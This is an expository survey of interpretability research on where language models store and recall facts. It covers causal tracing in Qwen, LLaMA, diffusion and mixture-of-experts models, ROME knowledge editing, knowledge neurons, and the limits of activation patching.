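The usual account of factual recall comes mostly from studies of GPT-2, GPT-J and Pythia, released between 2019 and 2023. Researchers have since traced facts in Llama 3, Qwen and other open models, some of which differ from GPT-2 in architecture or training. All of these models are much smaller than the strongest systems of 2026.

### Early attention in Qwen models

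The most direct challenge to the older account comes from Choe and colleagues, who tested 17 models from the GPT, LLaMA, Qwen and DeepSeek families, with 0.1 to 14 billion parameters. The DeepSeek models are Qwen and LLaMA models that DeepSeek fine-tuned on the output of its larger R1 model. The researchers conclude that Qwen-based models recall facts mainly through attention in the earliest layers, whereas GPT and LLaMA models rely on early feed-forward sublayers.

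The first of three experiments at the last subject token was causal tracing with noise. In GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-3.2-1B, restoring early feed-forward outputs recovered much of the answer's probability, as Meng and colleagues had found. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B and a DeepSeek model derived from it, restoring early attention outputs had a large effect.

The second experiment restored a clean state but held one kind of sublayer at its corrupted output. Choe and colleagues used the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, to choose the layers where each sublayer's effect was most concentrated. In the two Qwen-based models, the effect of attention was concentrated in the fourth layer. The table shows how much of the indirect effect disappeared when they severed the chosen layers.

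| Model | Feed-forward severed | Attention severed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 83.55% | 8.25% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 83.60% | −0.14% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 89.40% | 10.82% |
| GPT-2 XL | 69.52% | 31.32% |

Severing early attention did about a quarter as much damage in Qwen as in GPT-2 XL, but it should have done more if early attention were the main site of recall in Qwen. Severing feed-forward sublayers removed most of the effect in all four models, and more of it in Qwen than in GPT-2 XL.

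Choe and colleagues attribute the small effect of severing attention to information taking other routes between positions when one is blocked. A feed-forward sublayer works on each position separately, they argue, so severing it interrupts the computation directly. This explanation is plausible, but GPT-2 XL also has other routes through attention, and severing attention had a much larger effect there.

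In the third experiment, they set attention or feed-forward outputs to zero over five consecutive layers. Like Geva and colleagues, they then measured the share of top tokens related to the subject, but they also counted words with similar meanings. The similarity threshold accepts "computer" for "laptop" but narrowly rejects "movie" for "cinema". Removing early attention lowered this share substantially in the Qwen-based models, while GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-3.2-1B depended more on early feed-forward sublayers.

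The researchers consider this third test the most reliable for attention. But it also stops the last subject token from receiving the rest of the name. A model that processes "Needle" without "Space" will produce fewer words related to the Space Needle, even if its feed-forward sublayers store every fact about it. The test also measures related words, whereas the severing test measured the probability of the right answer. The two results could therefore differ without either being wrong.

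Early attention in Qwen might supply a clear representation of the subject, which feed-forward sublayers then use to look up the fact. This could explain all three results: restoring the attention output would help, removing attention from five layers would hurt, and severing feed-forward sublayers would still destroy most of the effect. Qwen would then differ from GPT-2 in how it identifies the subject, but not necessarily in where it stores the fact.

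Choe and colleagues tested part of this idea with 100 prompts whose subjects were single tokens, so that attention had no name to assemble. The early attention effect remained in the Qwen-based models, so assembling names can't be the whole explanation. But an attention head can also read from its own position, so its clean output may carry the identity of the uncorrupted subject. Restoring that output would then undo some of the noise whether or not the head's weights contain the fact.

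### Exceptions and possible causes

Results across the larger set of models don't consistently follow model family. In LLaMA-3.2-3B, restoration showed no clear attention effect at the last subject token, yet removing early attention clearly lowered the share of related words, as in Qwen. Early attention also contributed significantly in GPT-2 Large. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B gave inconsistent results when the researchers removed sublayers, while the 14B version depended on both attention and feed-forward sublayers. Across the Qwen family, the restoration results in the paper's appendix suggest that the two kinds of sublayer work together.

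Each model's results come from only 100 correctly answered prompts, a tenth of the number that Meng and colleagues used for GPT-2 XL, so some of the differences between models in the same family may be due to chance. The disagreement between methods is a bigger problem for the main claim, that Qwen relies more on attention than on feed-forward sublayers, which holds only if one sets aside the severing results.

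Choe and colleagues also looked for a design feature that could explain the early attention effect. Feed-forward width and grouped-query attention, in which several heads share keys and values, don't explain it. Qwen-2.5-14B and LLaMA-3.1-8B both use grouped-query attention and have feed-forward sublayers of similar width (13,824 and 14,336 neurons), but LLaMA behaved like GPT-2. The number of heads doesn't explain it either, since some Qwen models have fewer heads than GPT-2 XL and others have more. Meng and colleagues had suggested that models with fewer layers might rely more on early attention, but GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium showed no clear attention effect.

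The DeepSeek models built from Qwen generally showed the early attention effect in the restoration test, but the one built from LLaMA did not. Fine-tuning seems to have preserved each original model's pattern, which suggests that the pattern forms during pretraining.

Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, found a weaker attention effect when they traced several hundred facts in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, restoring ten layers at a time. Early feed-forward sublayers at the last subject token had the largest effect, and early attention had a secondary one. This matches the mixed results in Choe and colleagues' appendix better than their main finding. Early attention probably does more in Qwen2.5 than in most GPT-2 models, but the evidence doesn't show that it replaces feed-forward sublayers.

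### Models without a one-way mask

Park and Jo mainly studied masked diffusion models, which learn to fill in masked words anywhere in a text instead of predicting the next one. To write an answer, the models start with a row of masks and replace them over several steps. Their attention runs in both directions, so every position can attend to the whole text.

This removes the standard explanation for the importance of the last subject token, because in a diffusion model "Space" can read "Needle" too.

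Park and Jo compared two diffusion models with ordinary models of similar size. They paired LLaDA-8B, which was trained from scratch, with LLaMA-3-8B, and Dream-7B with Qwen2.5-7B, whose weights it started from. To trace a fact in the diffusion models, they added eight masks after the prompt and measured the answer's probability at the first mask. They used a single pass because filling in the masks over several steps would mix the effects of different layers.

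Both diffusion models had an early feed-forward site at the last subject token and a late attention site at the answer position. LLaDA provides the stronger evidence, because Dream could have inherited the pattern from Qwen. It is unclear why the last subject token keeps its role in LLaDA, since a one-way mask can't be the reason.

The early site was weaker in the diffusion models. To check whether lower confidence alone explained this, Park and Jo compared facts to which both models in a pair gave similar probabilities. LLaDA's peak was still 18–57% as high as LLaMA's, and Dream's was 41–72% as high as Qwen's. Park and Jo conclude that diffusion models spread recall over more layers and positions. Restoration may also work less well because a restored state can receive corrupted information from positions on both sides, though recall could still be more widely spread.

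Two other methods supported the early site. The researchers set feed-forward outputs to zero over ten layers, and used gradients to estimate each output's importance. Both ranked the layers in nearly the same order as causal tracing, with rank correlations of 0.90 to 0.98. But these checks covered only feed-forward sublayers in LLaDA and Dream, so they can't confirm that feed-forward sublayers matter more than attention.

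The token position of the strongest early effect is less consistent than its layer. In three further pairs of models, this effect peaked at the last subject token in five of the six models. The exception was DiffuGPT-m, a small diffusion model built from GPT-2 medium, where it peaked at the first subject token.

### How many layers the subject needs

Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, asked which layers have to process a subject before the model can answer. They tested LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B on 2,000 CounterFact prompts each, such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", where the correct completion is "German".

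Their first operation, "lock", copies the subject's states after a chosen layer into all later layers. Other positions can still read the subject, but later layers can't process it further. The researchers looked for the earliest layer at which they could lock the subject without changing the answer. On average, this was layer 4.61 of LLaMA's 32 and layer 7.97 of Qwen's 36, although some facts needed processing up to layer 15 or 20.

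These results are consistent with earlier evidence that the computation that matters at the subject's position happens in early layers. They don't show that the state there contains "German" by layer 5, because later layers still process the rest of the prompt, and feed-forward sublayers at the answer position could supply the language from a state that only identifies Merkel.

Another test suggests that the locked state is often not enough by itself. Hochman and colleagues put this state into all later layers but replaced the subject's earlier states with those of a different subject. LLaMA then failed to give the right answer in 44.5% of cases and Qwen in 56.05%. These failures may have occurred because other positions lacked information they normally read from the subject in earlier layers. The replacement states may also have pushed the models toward a wrong answer in some cases.

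In about 15% of paths, the model had to pass clean information from the subject to later positions in the first layer, probably before it had retrieved a specific fact. This fits poorly with a strict sequence in which the model completes the lookup at the subject before attention copies the result.

### Skipped layers and alternative paths

The second operation, "isolate", tests whether the subject can skip some layers. Suppose the candidate path consists of layers 4 and 8. Layer 4 receives Merkel's original embedding, and layer 8 receives the output of layer 4. Each skipped layer receives the corresponding state from a prompt about Bill Gates, whose mother tongue is English. If the model still answers "German", it did not need the skipped layers to process Merkel's name.

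To build each path, Hochman and colleagues started from the embedding and made the longest jump that preserved the answer, then repeated the search from the layer they had reached. They stopped when the subject needed no more processing. At least one layer could be skipped in 33.1% of LLaMA's paths and 78.6% of Qwen's.

The paths still included most of the layers up to their ends. If we count layers from zero, the reported averages imply that LLaMA's paths used about 4.9 of 5.6 layers, and Qwen's about 7.0 of 9.0. The results therefore support the view that retrieving a fact takes several layers rather than one. The evidence that these layers are scattered is much stronger for Qwen than for LLaMA.

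When the researchers allowed paths to end later, they found a different working path for 80.1% of facts in LLaMA and 82.7% in Qwen. These paths ended on average at layer 13.93 in LLaMA and 18.06 in Qwen. Joining the start of one path to the end of the other produced at least one more working path for about a third of the prompts. A model can therefore still recall the same fact after many changes to the layers that process its subject.

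The depth of the alternative paths depends on how Hochman and colleagues filled the skipped layers. When they used the state from the most recent layer on the path instead of the states for Bill Gates, the paths ended later on average, at layer 17.73 instead of 13.93 in LLaMA and 20.87 instead of 18.06 in Qwen. The number of layers on each path changed little. They suggest that conflicting information about another subject makes the model compute the answer earlier. Their search also selects the longest possible jump, so it tends to postpone processing where possible.

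It's also unclear whether the model uses these alternative paths in a normal run. They may matter only when researchers interfere with the usual path, like the backup heads that take over after an ablation. The authors suggest that they may be remnants of training. But the search tried only a few of the possible combinations and could have missed many other working paths.

Every step in this method replaces or reuses the output of a whole layer, so it can't separate the effects of attention sublayers from those of feed-forward sublayers. An early endpoint is therefore consistent with both a lookup in feed-forward sublayers and the early attention effect in Qwen2.5. Researchers would have to repeat the search on each kind of sublayer separately to tell these explanations apart.

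### Tracing individual experts

Some newer models replace each feed-forward sublayer with a mixture of experts, a set of smaller feed-forward networks. A router selects a few of these experts for each token. Restoring the whole sublayer can show that it matters, but not which experts are responsible.

*Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (Lu, Modarressi and colleagues, 2026) applied causal tracing to two mixture-of-experts models. For each token, Qwen3-30B-A3B uses eight of the 128 experts in each layer, and Mixtral-8x7B uses two of eight. For each model, the researchers took 256 CounterFact facts and added noise to the subject. They restored the experts' combined output at the answer position and measured the change in the logit difference between the true object and CounterFact's false one. They used half of the facts to choose a layer and an expert,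 and the other half to test the choice.

To restore a single expert, they calculated

change(e) = contribution(e, clean run) − contribution(e, corrupted run)

and added this vector to the mixture's output in the corrupted run. They kept the router's choices fixed, so an expert that neither run used had no effect.

In Qwen3, restoring the whole mixture in layer 44 of 48 raised the logit difference by 0.901. Restoring only expert 69 raised it by 0.463, about 51.4% of the full effect and 0.400 more than restoring other active experts in that layer. When Lu and colleagues inserted the expert's change from a different fact, the logit difference fell by 0.032, so the content of the expert's output was specific to the prompt.

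This doesn't show that expert 69 stores these facts. It was active on 116 of the 128 test prompts, which covered many relations, and it acts at the answer position, in a late layer. By then, attention may already have supplied information about the subject, which the expert could convert into a preference for the right answer. Restoring the expert never made the correct token the model's top prediction.

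Mixtral gave a different result. Restoring the mixture in layer 19 raised the logit difference by 0.457, but the selected expert recovered only 0.099, less than the other active experts did on average. The pair chosen by the router did better than random pairs, but many random pairs contained experts that neither run used and that therefore had no effect. In a stricter comparison, Lu and colleagues used only experts that were active in the clean or corrupted run. On the 70 prompts where other pairs could be formed from these experts, the router's pair still recovered 0.176 more than the alternatives.

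The two models differ in training data, tokeniser and many other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the number of experts as the cause. Lu and colleagues also patched only the answer position, so they did not test the early site at the subject, though their results add detail about the late role of feed-forward sublayers.

### Why either kind of sublayer can store facts

The Qwen results would be easier to dismiss if attention were unable to store facts. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, proved that it can. They start with a single matrix that links each input vector e to an output vector u:

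W = u₁e₁ᵀ + u₂e₂ᵀ + … + u_N e_Nᵀ

Suppose the matrix stores two facts, one linking the Space Needle to Seattle and the other linking the Eiffel Tower to Paris. Multiplying it by the vector for the Space Needle gives

W e_Needle = (e_Needle · e_Needle) u_Seattle + (e_Eiffel · e_Needle) u_Paris

If all vectors have length 1, the first dot product is 1. The second is close to 0 when the vectors are random and have many dimensions. The output is therefore close to the vector for Seattle, with a little interference from Paris. A d × d matrix can store roughly d² such links, apart from logarithmic factors, so its capacity grows in proportion to its number of parameters. The same is true of a feed-forward sublayer.

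Nichani and colleagues then considered a transformer with one attention sublayer followed by one feed-forward sublayer. Each prompt contains a subject and a relation among irrelevant tokens, and the model must give the right answer at the end. With S subjects and R relations, there are S × R facts to store. The researchers proved that two designs can answer every prompt correctly.

In the first design, attention stores the facts. The heads attend to the subject and the relation, and their value and output matrices convert each into a sum of possible answers. "France" promotes every answer the model associates with France, including Paris, and "capital" promotes all capitals. Paris scores highest because both promote it. Chughtai and colleagues found a similar additive pattern among heads in Pythia-2.8B.

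In the second design, attention only copies the vectors for "France" and "capital" to the final position. The feed-forward sublayer receives their sum and converts it into "Paris". This resembles the step from "Poland" to "Warsaw" that Merullo and colleagues found in GPT-2 Medium, except that the theoretical sublayer stores a separate answer for each combination.

Both designs need a number of parameters roughly proportional to the number of facts, in the attention layers for the first design and in the feed-forward layers for the second. Both also need enough attention capacity to find the relevant tokens. When Nichani and colleagues trained small models on 1,024 facts, they could replace feed-forward parameters with attention parameters, or the reverse, and keep accuracy close to 100%.

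In a standard transformer layer, feed-forward sublayers have about twice as many parameters as attention, which gives them more room for facts. But the theory doesn't predict how a model with spare capacity in both will divide them. It also uses random embeddings and only one layer, so it has no counterpart to the separate stages of recall in a deep model. Nichani and colleagues leave open whether large models store facts this way. Still, the result means that researchers can't tell where a fact is stored from the architecture alone, since two models with similar designs could store the same fact in different sublayers if they were trained differently.

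### How the roles form during training

Training may also affect when a model learns each part of a fact. In a simplified attention model, Nichani and colleagues proved that learning can pass through a stage where the model uses the relation but not the subject. Asked for the capital of France, it gives the capital of a random country. It learns which capital belongs to which country only later. The proof assumes many more subjects than relations. *Muon Learns Facts Better* (2026) uses the same task to study how the optimiser, the rule that updates a model's weights, affects this sequence.

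In *Time Course MechInterp*, Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) studied OLMo-7B at 40 points during training and in its final version, using 160 facts about places and people. For each predicted token, they traced the largest contributions back through the network and recorded which heads and feed-forward sublayers took part. They classified each component by whether it contributed to text in general, to names and answers, to one relation, or to a single fact.

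The number of active heads rose from 113 to 423 of the model's 1,024. At first, most were general. The number of heads specific to a single fact's answer grew from 11 to 99, but these roles were unstable. Only 20% of the heads that were answer-specific in either the last snapshot or the final model were answer-specific in both. However, the two were separated by much training, since the snapshot was taken after 838 billion tokens and the final model was trained on about 2.7 trillion.

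*How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?* (2025) also found that the roles of attention heads change as models learn new facts through further pretraining. Mover heads, which carry information from the subject to the answer position, were almost absent at first but became more common, while the share of relation heads fell. Most of this change was in the middle and later layers, and the proportions then stabilised.

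Feed-forward sublayers looked steadier than attention heads in OLMo. All 32 took part throughout training, and most kept a general role, though many shifted towards particular relations once the model answered over 80% of prompts correctly. Hakimi and colleagues warn that the difference may come partly from their method. They used a threshold of 0.1 for heads and 0.9 for feed-forward sublayers. They also treated each feed-forward sublayer as one unit despite its thousands of neurons, so individual neurons could change roles while the sublayer appears stable.

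## Whether locating a fact predicts where to edit it

If a model stores a fact where causal tracing points, changing the weights there should be the best way to change the fact. Meng and colleagues tested their tracing results by editing those weights, and the edits worked well. Later experiments showed that edits to many other layers work nearly as well, and that tracing a particular fact gives almost no help in choosing which layer to edit.

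### The ROME edit

Causal tracing changes activations during a single run, so it doesn't test the weights directly. Meng and colleagues therefore used a method they called Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) to write new facts into the weights of one feed-forward sublayer. To make the model output "Paris" as the Space Needle's location, ROME changes only W_out, the sublayer's second matrix. It treats W_out as a memory that returns a value for each key. The key is the list of neuron activations at "Needle", and the value is the sublayer's output there.

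The edit has three steps. To find the key k*, ROME runs the model on the subject's name after 50 short random texts and averages the neuron activations at the last subject token. To find the value v*, it uses gradient descent to search for an output vector that makes the model answer "Paris". A penalty keeps the model's predictions after "Space Needle is a" close to the original ones, so that the model still treats the subject as a landmark. The last step changes the matrix:

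W_new = W_out + Λ (C⁻¹k*)ᵀ

Λ = (v* − W_out k*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀ k*)

The matrix C, estimated from Wikipedia text, describes which neurons tend to be active together. Multiplying W_new by k* gives exactly v*. For another subject with key k, the output changes by Λ × (C⁻¹k*)ᵀk, which is small if the two keys have little in common. The change to the weights has rank one because it is the product of one column and one row.

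Meng and colleagues tested ROME on 7,500 CounterFact records in GPT-2 XL. The first two columns below show how often the new answer was more likely than the true one, on the edited prompt and on paraphrases. The last column shows how often the true answer remained more likely than the new one for similar subjects, which the edit should not affect.

| Method | Edited prompt | Paraphrases | Similar subjects |
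|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

Fine-tuning without a limit on weight changes also changed the answers for many similar subjects. Adding the limit often left the edit failing on paraphrases. ROME mostly avoided both problems. After ROME changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, GPT-2 XL wrote that he worked with "a fellow physician", but it still described the physicist Robert Millikan as an astronomer, as it had before the edit.

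The researchers also tried the edit at each combination of layer and token. It worked best at the last subject token and generalised best around layer 18, close to the peak they had found with causal tracing. When they edited attention weights in late layers instead, the model repeated the new answer without generalising. They took the match between the editing and tracing results as confirmation that the middle feed-forward sublayers store facts.

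### Comparing tracing and editing fact by fact

The match was between two averages over many facts, so it doesn't show that each fact is easiest to edit in the layer where tracing places it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), using 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J completes correctly. Tracing placed many of them outside the layers researchers usually edit, for example in layers 1–3 or 16–20.

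For each fact, they restored feed-forward outputs five layers at a time. They defined a layer's tracing effect as the largest share of the answer's lost probability that this recovered at any token. They then used ROME to insert the false answer at each of nine layers separately and calculated

rewrite score = [P(false answer, edited) − P(false answer, original)] / [1 − P(false answer, original)]

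A score of 1 means that the edit raised the false answer's probability as far as possible.

At layer 6, the default for ROME in GPT-J, the correlation between the tracing effect and the rewrite score was −0.13. Facts with a stronger tracing effect at that layer were slightly harder to edit there. At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. Layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in the rewrite score, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

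This first result is less decisive than it looks, because ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last. That left little difference between the other layers for tracing to explain, and much of the 94.7% probably comes from edits failing at the last layer. But Hase and colleagues also found no useful relation when they scored edits on paraphrases or similar subjects, used GPT-2 XL or another dataset, or traced only the last subject token.

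### Editing tasks closer to tracing

Inserting a false answer also differs from restoring a true one, so Hase and colleagues designed four other tasks that more closely resemble causal tracing.

| Task | Subject in the prompt | Aim of the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Error injection (the original task) | Intact | Make a false answer more likely |
| Tracing reversal | Intact | Produce the answer that the model gives when the subject is noisy |
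| Fact erasure | Intact | Make the true answer less likely |
| Fact amplification | Intact | Make the true answer more likely |
| Fact forcing | Noisy | Make the true answer more likely |

They used four editing methods on each of the new tasks: ROME, a related method that spreads the change over several layers, fine-tuning of one layer, and fine-tuning of five layers. On average, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance in these experiments. Adding the tracing results never explained more than another 3.2 percentage points, although an average of 41.5% remained to be explained. This answers most of the objection about ROME's uniformly high scores.

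Hase and colleagues found the clearest relation when they used fine-tuning for fact forcing, the task most like tracing. In the best case, adding the tracing effect raised the explained variance from 63.4% to 66.6%. Fact amplification, which has the same aim but leaves the subject intact, showed no comparable relation, so the connection between tracing and editing here seems to come from the noise. Fact forcing has little practical use, and even for this task they found it better to ignore the trace and always edit an early-to-middle layer.

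The two studies are compatible. Averaged over many facts, the middle layers have large tracing effects, and ROME edits work well there. Once this average pattern is known, tracing an individual fact adds almost no information about where to edit it. Hase and colleagues tested only short English prompts and models with up to 6 billion parameters, so their numbers may not hold for larger models or other kinds of knowledge.

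### Storage, flow and editability

A fact's location can mean where the weights store it, where the information flows during a run, or where a change to the weights would alter the answer. Suppose the feed-forward sublayer in layer 5 adds 4 to the score for "Seattle" at "Needle", the one in layer 12 adds nothing about the city, and attention heads in layer 20 copy the city to "downtown". Layer 5 then stores the fact, and the information flows through the stream at "Needle" from layer 5 to layer 20. But an edit that makes layer 12 add 6 to the score for "Paris" would change the model's answer to "Paris", because 6 is more than 4.

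In this example, tracing the feed-forward outputs would correctly point to layer 5, and editing layer 12 would still work. The results of Hase and colleagues therefore show that successfully editing a layer can't confirm that the layer stored the original fact, but they don't show that tracing finds the wrong place.

Hase and colleagues suggest that tracing shows where a model's internal states carry information about a fact, which is a different question from where to intervene. They also suggest that an edit can override information built up over five or ten other layers. In their words, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They find this surprising, because later layers depend on receiving the right input from earlier ones, and randomly swapping a transformer's layers badly damages it.

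Hochman and colleagues found that a subject usually has to pass through several layers before the model can answer. As another explanation, they propose that an edit succeeds if it changes any necessary step in this process, whether or not the fact is stored there. This would explain why edits to several early layers work. It explains the high scores at layer 25 of GPT-J less easily, because the models they studied usually finished the necessary processing of the subject in the first third of their layers. The idea that an edit overrides the earlier information explains those late successes better. Hochman and colleagues did not edit any weights, so their proposal still needs a test that compares edits to necessary and unnecessary layers for the same fact.

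Where a model stores a fact could matter more when the aim is to remove the fact completely than it did in the tests by Hase and colleagues. Overriding a fact may be enough to change an answer, but the old information can remain in the residual stream, where someone might extract it in another way. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) therefore proposes editing the feed-forward sublayers that look up a fact instead of the later components that extract it. For facts about athletes' sports, the paper identifies the lookup layers by training classifiers on internal activations, following the Google DeepMind study of Pythia.

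### Newer comparisons

Later work on editing mostly accepts that tracing is a poor guide to the best layer to edit. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) cites follow-up studies that found the same weak relation in other models, and instead chooses layers using the gradients for the old and new facts. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) argues that the result makes the compute-intensive tracing step hard to justify. It also warns that editing success falls sharply under conditions closer to real use, so high scores on single edits may exaggerate how well any layer works.

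The traced layer can also change with the wording of the prompt. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), which describes a tool for tracing and editing facts, the trace pointed to layer 18 for "The Space Needle is located in downtown" but to layer 14 for "You can find the Space Needle in downtown". Traces of three prompts about the Eiffel Tower pointed to layers 12, 16 and 20. The weights are the same for every wording, so a single storage layer can't explain these differences. The model might store the fact in several layers, or the wording might change when the model uses the information. These are only a few examples, but they are a problem for any method that traces one prompt and then edits one layer.

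### Whether a successful edit is evidence of location

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested how much an edit can show about location. They studied a general tendency to give true answers, not individual facts, in Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads. An earlier method, inference-time intervention, trains a classifier on each head's output to distinguish true answers from false ones. It then selects the 16 heads with the most accurate classifiers and adds a fixed vector to the output of each, which makes the model more truthful.

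Wang and Veitch first compared these heads with 16 sets of 16 random heads. The selected heads did much better, and the random ones often had no noticeable effect. This may not show that the selected heads represent truthfulness, because the method calculates its vectors from the same activations that it uses to select the heads. A head with an inaccurate classifier may do worse because it receives a poor vector.

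To remove this problem, they trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads, using pairs of true and false answers. Editing random heads was now often as effective as editing the selected heads, and about as effective as editing all the heads. They then tried 24 random heads one at a time, and five worked as well alone. None of the five had an accurate classifier. So even if editing one head has nearly the best possible effect, that doesn't show the head has a special role, because editing other heads can work as well.

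A general tendency may be easier to change from many places than a single fact, so the experiment doesn't show that random heads would work for the Space Needle. The selected heads also kept a small advantage on multiple-choice questions, where the model scores fixed answers instead of writing its own. But the same standard applies to ROME, whose successful edits support a location only if equally well-designed edits elsewhere do worse. Meng and colleagues compared layers and found that edits to the middle ones generalised best, which is better evidence than the high success rate alone. It still shows only where a new fact is easiest to add, which may not be where the model stored the old one.

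### Knowledge neurons

Some researchers have looked for facts in individual neurons instead of whole sublayers. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, studied BERT, a 12-layer model that reads text in both directions and fills in blanks, such as "The capital of Ireland is ___". They gave each feed-forward neuron at the blank a score:

score = w × ∫₀¹ P′(αw) dα

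Here w is the neuron's normal activation, P(x) is the probability of the right answer when the neuron's activation is x, and P′ is its derivative. They approximated the integral in 20 steps. Since only one neuron changes in this formula, the integral works out to

score = P(w) − P(0)

The score therefore approximates how much probability the answer would lose if we ablated that neuron by setting it to zero.

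High scores can also come from neurons that respond to grammar or to particular words. To filter these out, Dai and colleagues compared about nine wordings of each fact. For each wording, they selected neurons that scored at least 20% of the maximum, then kept those selected for most wordings. They started with a threshold of 70% of the wordings and adjusted it until facts had two to five neurons on average. They called the remaining neurons knowledge neurons. A typical fact had about four, mostly in the top layers. Two facts shared 1.23 knowledge neurons on average if they had the same relation, and almost none otherwise.

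Setting a fact's neurons to zero lowered the right answer's probability by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. Making the same changes to neurons chosen for their high activation had almost no effect. The first result is partly a consequence of the method, which selects neurons because removing them lowers the probability. Text that the researchers collected from the web provides better evidence that the neurons respond to particular facts. The neurons were much more active when a passage contained both the subject and the object, with the object masked, than when it contained only the subject.

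Dai and colleagues also edited facts by subtracting the embedding of the old answer from the neurons' outgoing vectors and adding eight times the embedding of the new one. The new answer became the top prediction in 34.4% of cases, compared with none when they changed random neurons. The method did much worse in GPT-2 XL, where Meng and colleagues found that the new answer was more likely than the true one in 28.7% of cases, compared with 22.2% without any edit.

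The two studies also point to different places. Dai and colleagues looked only at the position of the blank and found neurons mainly in the top layers, while Meng and colleagues edited the middle layers at the subject. A top-layer neuron at the blank could help turn information about Ireland into "Dublin" without storing the fact. Successful edits at both places would be hard to explain if editing worked only where a model stores a fact.

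### Facts or token patterns

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, tested whether the same method also finds neurons for grammar, using sentences in which a word such as "this" or "those" has to agree with a noun. In BERT, the method found one neuron for the singular and one for the plural. The plural neuron appeared for every combination of "these" or "those" with a noun. Both neurons were in the same upper layers as the neurons for facts, and the method singled them out about as clearly as it did the neurons for facts.

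Setting the plural neuron to zero made plural words such as "these", "two" and "several" less likely. It also affected "scattered", which often comes before plural nouns but can be used with singular ones, as in "scattered rioting". Niu and colleagues conclude that the neuron reflects which words tend to occur together, not a rule of grammar. Changing the neurons switched at most 5.2% of the model's predictions from the grammatical form to the ungrammatical one, although the probabilities shifted considerably.

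Niu and colleagues also gave ROME harder tests in GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-2 7B. If an edit makes Rome the capital of Canada, a model that has learned this as a fact should also complete "Rome is the capital of" with "Canada". The edited models passed such reversed tests in only 24–34% of cases, although at least 96% of the edits succeeded. In another test, the researchers changed a person's field of work, for example from philosophy to linguistics, and checked whether the model would call the person a linguist. GPT-2 XL did so in 52% of cases and LLaMA-2 in 58%. The researchers argue from these results that feed-forward sublayers store "token expression patterns", not knowledge.

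The reversed tests are weaker evidence for this than they seem. Meng and colleagues had already noted that GPT models store the two directions of a fact separately, so changing both takes two edits. An edit that changes only one direction may therefore match how the model stores facts. Whether a one-way association counts as knowledge is partly a question of definition. The failures with related words are stronger evidence, because a model that treats linguistics as someone's field should be able to call that person a linguist.

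The results on grammar matter more for the question of location. If the same search also finds a few influential neurons for plural nouns, finding such neurons for a fact doesn't show that the model has a special store for facts in those neurons. Niu and colleagues also traced grammatical agreement in GPT-2 XL and did not find the separate early and late sites that Meng and colleagues had described. They report that these sites are also missing from the traces of many individual facts.

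Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Knowledge Localization* that assigning each fact to a fixed set of neurons is too rigid and neglects attention. They propose that the neurons involved depend on how a question is asked as well as on the fact. This would fit the layer changes in *KnowledgeDebugger*, though those come from tracing layers, not scoring neurons.

### Planting facts in known places

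None of these studies has an independent record of where the model stores a fact. If researchers use one method to define the right location and then test another against it, they learn only whether the two methods agree. *LACUNA* (2026) avoids this by choosing the parameters that will store new information before training the model on it. Researchers can then check whether a method for removing knowledge targets those parameters.

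The same approach could distinguish between the explanations for the results of Hase and colleagues. Researchers could plant a fact in one layer, trace it, and then try to change it from every layer. If tracing found the right layer but edits worked equally well in other layers, overriding would be the likely explanation. If tracing pointed to a different layer, it would be following the flow of information instead of finding where it is stored. The test would not show whether a model stores facts from ordinary training in the same way, since planting a fact forces it into a place the model might not have used.

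## What patching and ablation results can establish

Researchers have to infer where a model recalls a fact, mostly from the effects of patching and ablation, unless they planted the fact themselves. To explain those effects, they usually assume that a component's measured effect stays the same when another component changes, that the model could reach the altered states in normal use, and that only one explanation fits the results. Recent work questions each assumption, mostly using tasks other than factual recall.

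### Whether an effect carries over

Suppose patching an attention head at "downtown" raises the logit difference in favour of "Seattle" by 0.5. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) explains why patching one component at a time generally can't show whether the head would still add 0.5 if an earlier head produced a different output.

They consider two components, A and B, where B reads A's output. They summarise each output by one number, a for A and b for B. In the simplest case the connection is affine, so b = ma + c. If researchers patch A, B recomputes its output, and the pair of numbers moves along this line. If they patch B, a stays at its normal value a₀. Patching one component at a time therefore reaches only two lines, which Kadu and colleagues call arms. The following interaction term is zero on both:

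g = (a − a₀)(b − ma − c)

Two different mechanisms can make the same predictions for every single patch. For example, suppose a model computes b = 2a, with normal values a = 1 and b = 2. One proposed mechanism produces the score a + b, and a rival produces a + b + g, where g = (a − 1)(b − 2a). Patching only a still gives b = 2a, and patching only b leaves a = 1, so g is zero in both cases. Adding any multiple of g to the score therefore leaves all single-patch predictions unchanged.

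| Run | a | b | First mechanism | Rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Patch A, let B recompute | 3 | 6 | 9 | 9 |
| Patch B | 1 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Patch A, keep B at its normal output | 3 | 2 | 5 | −3 |
| Patch A and B | 3 | 5 | 8 | 6 |

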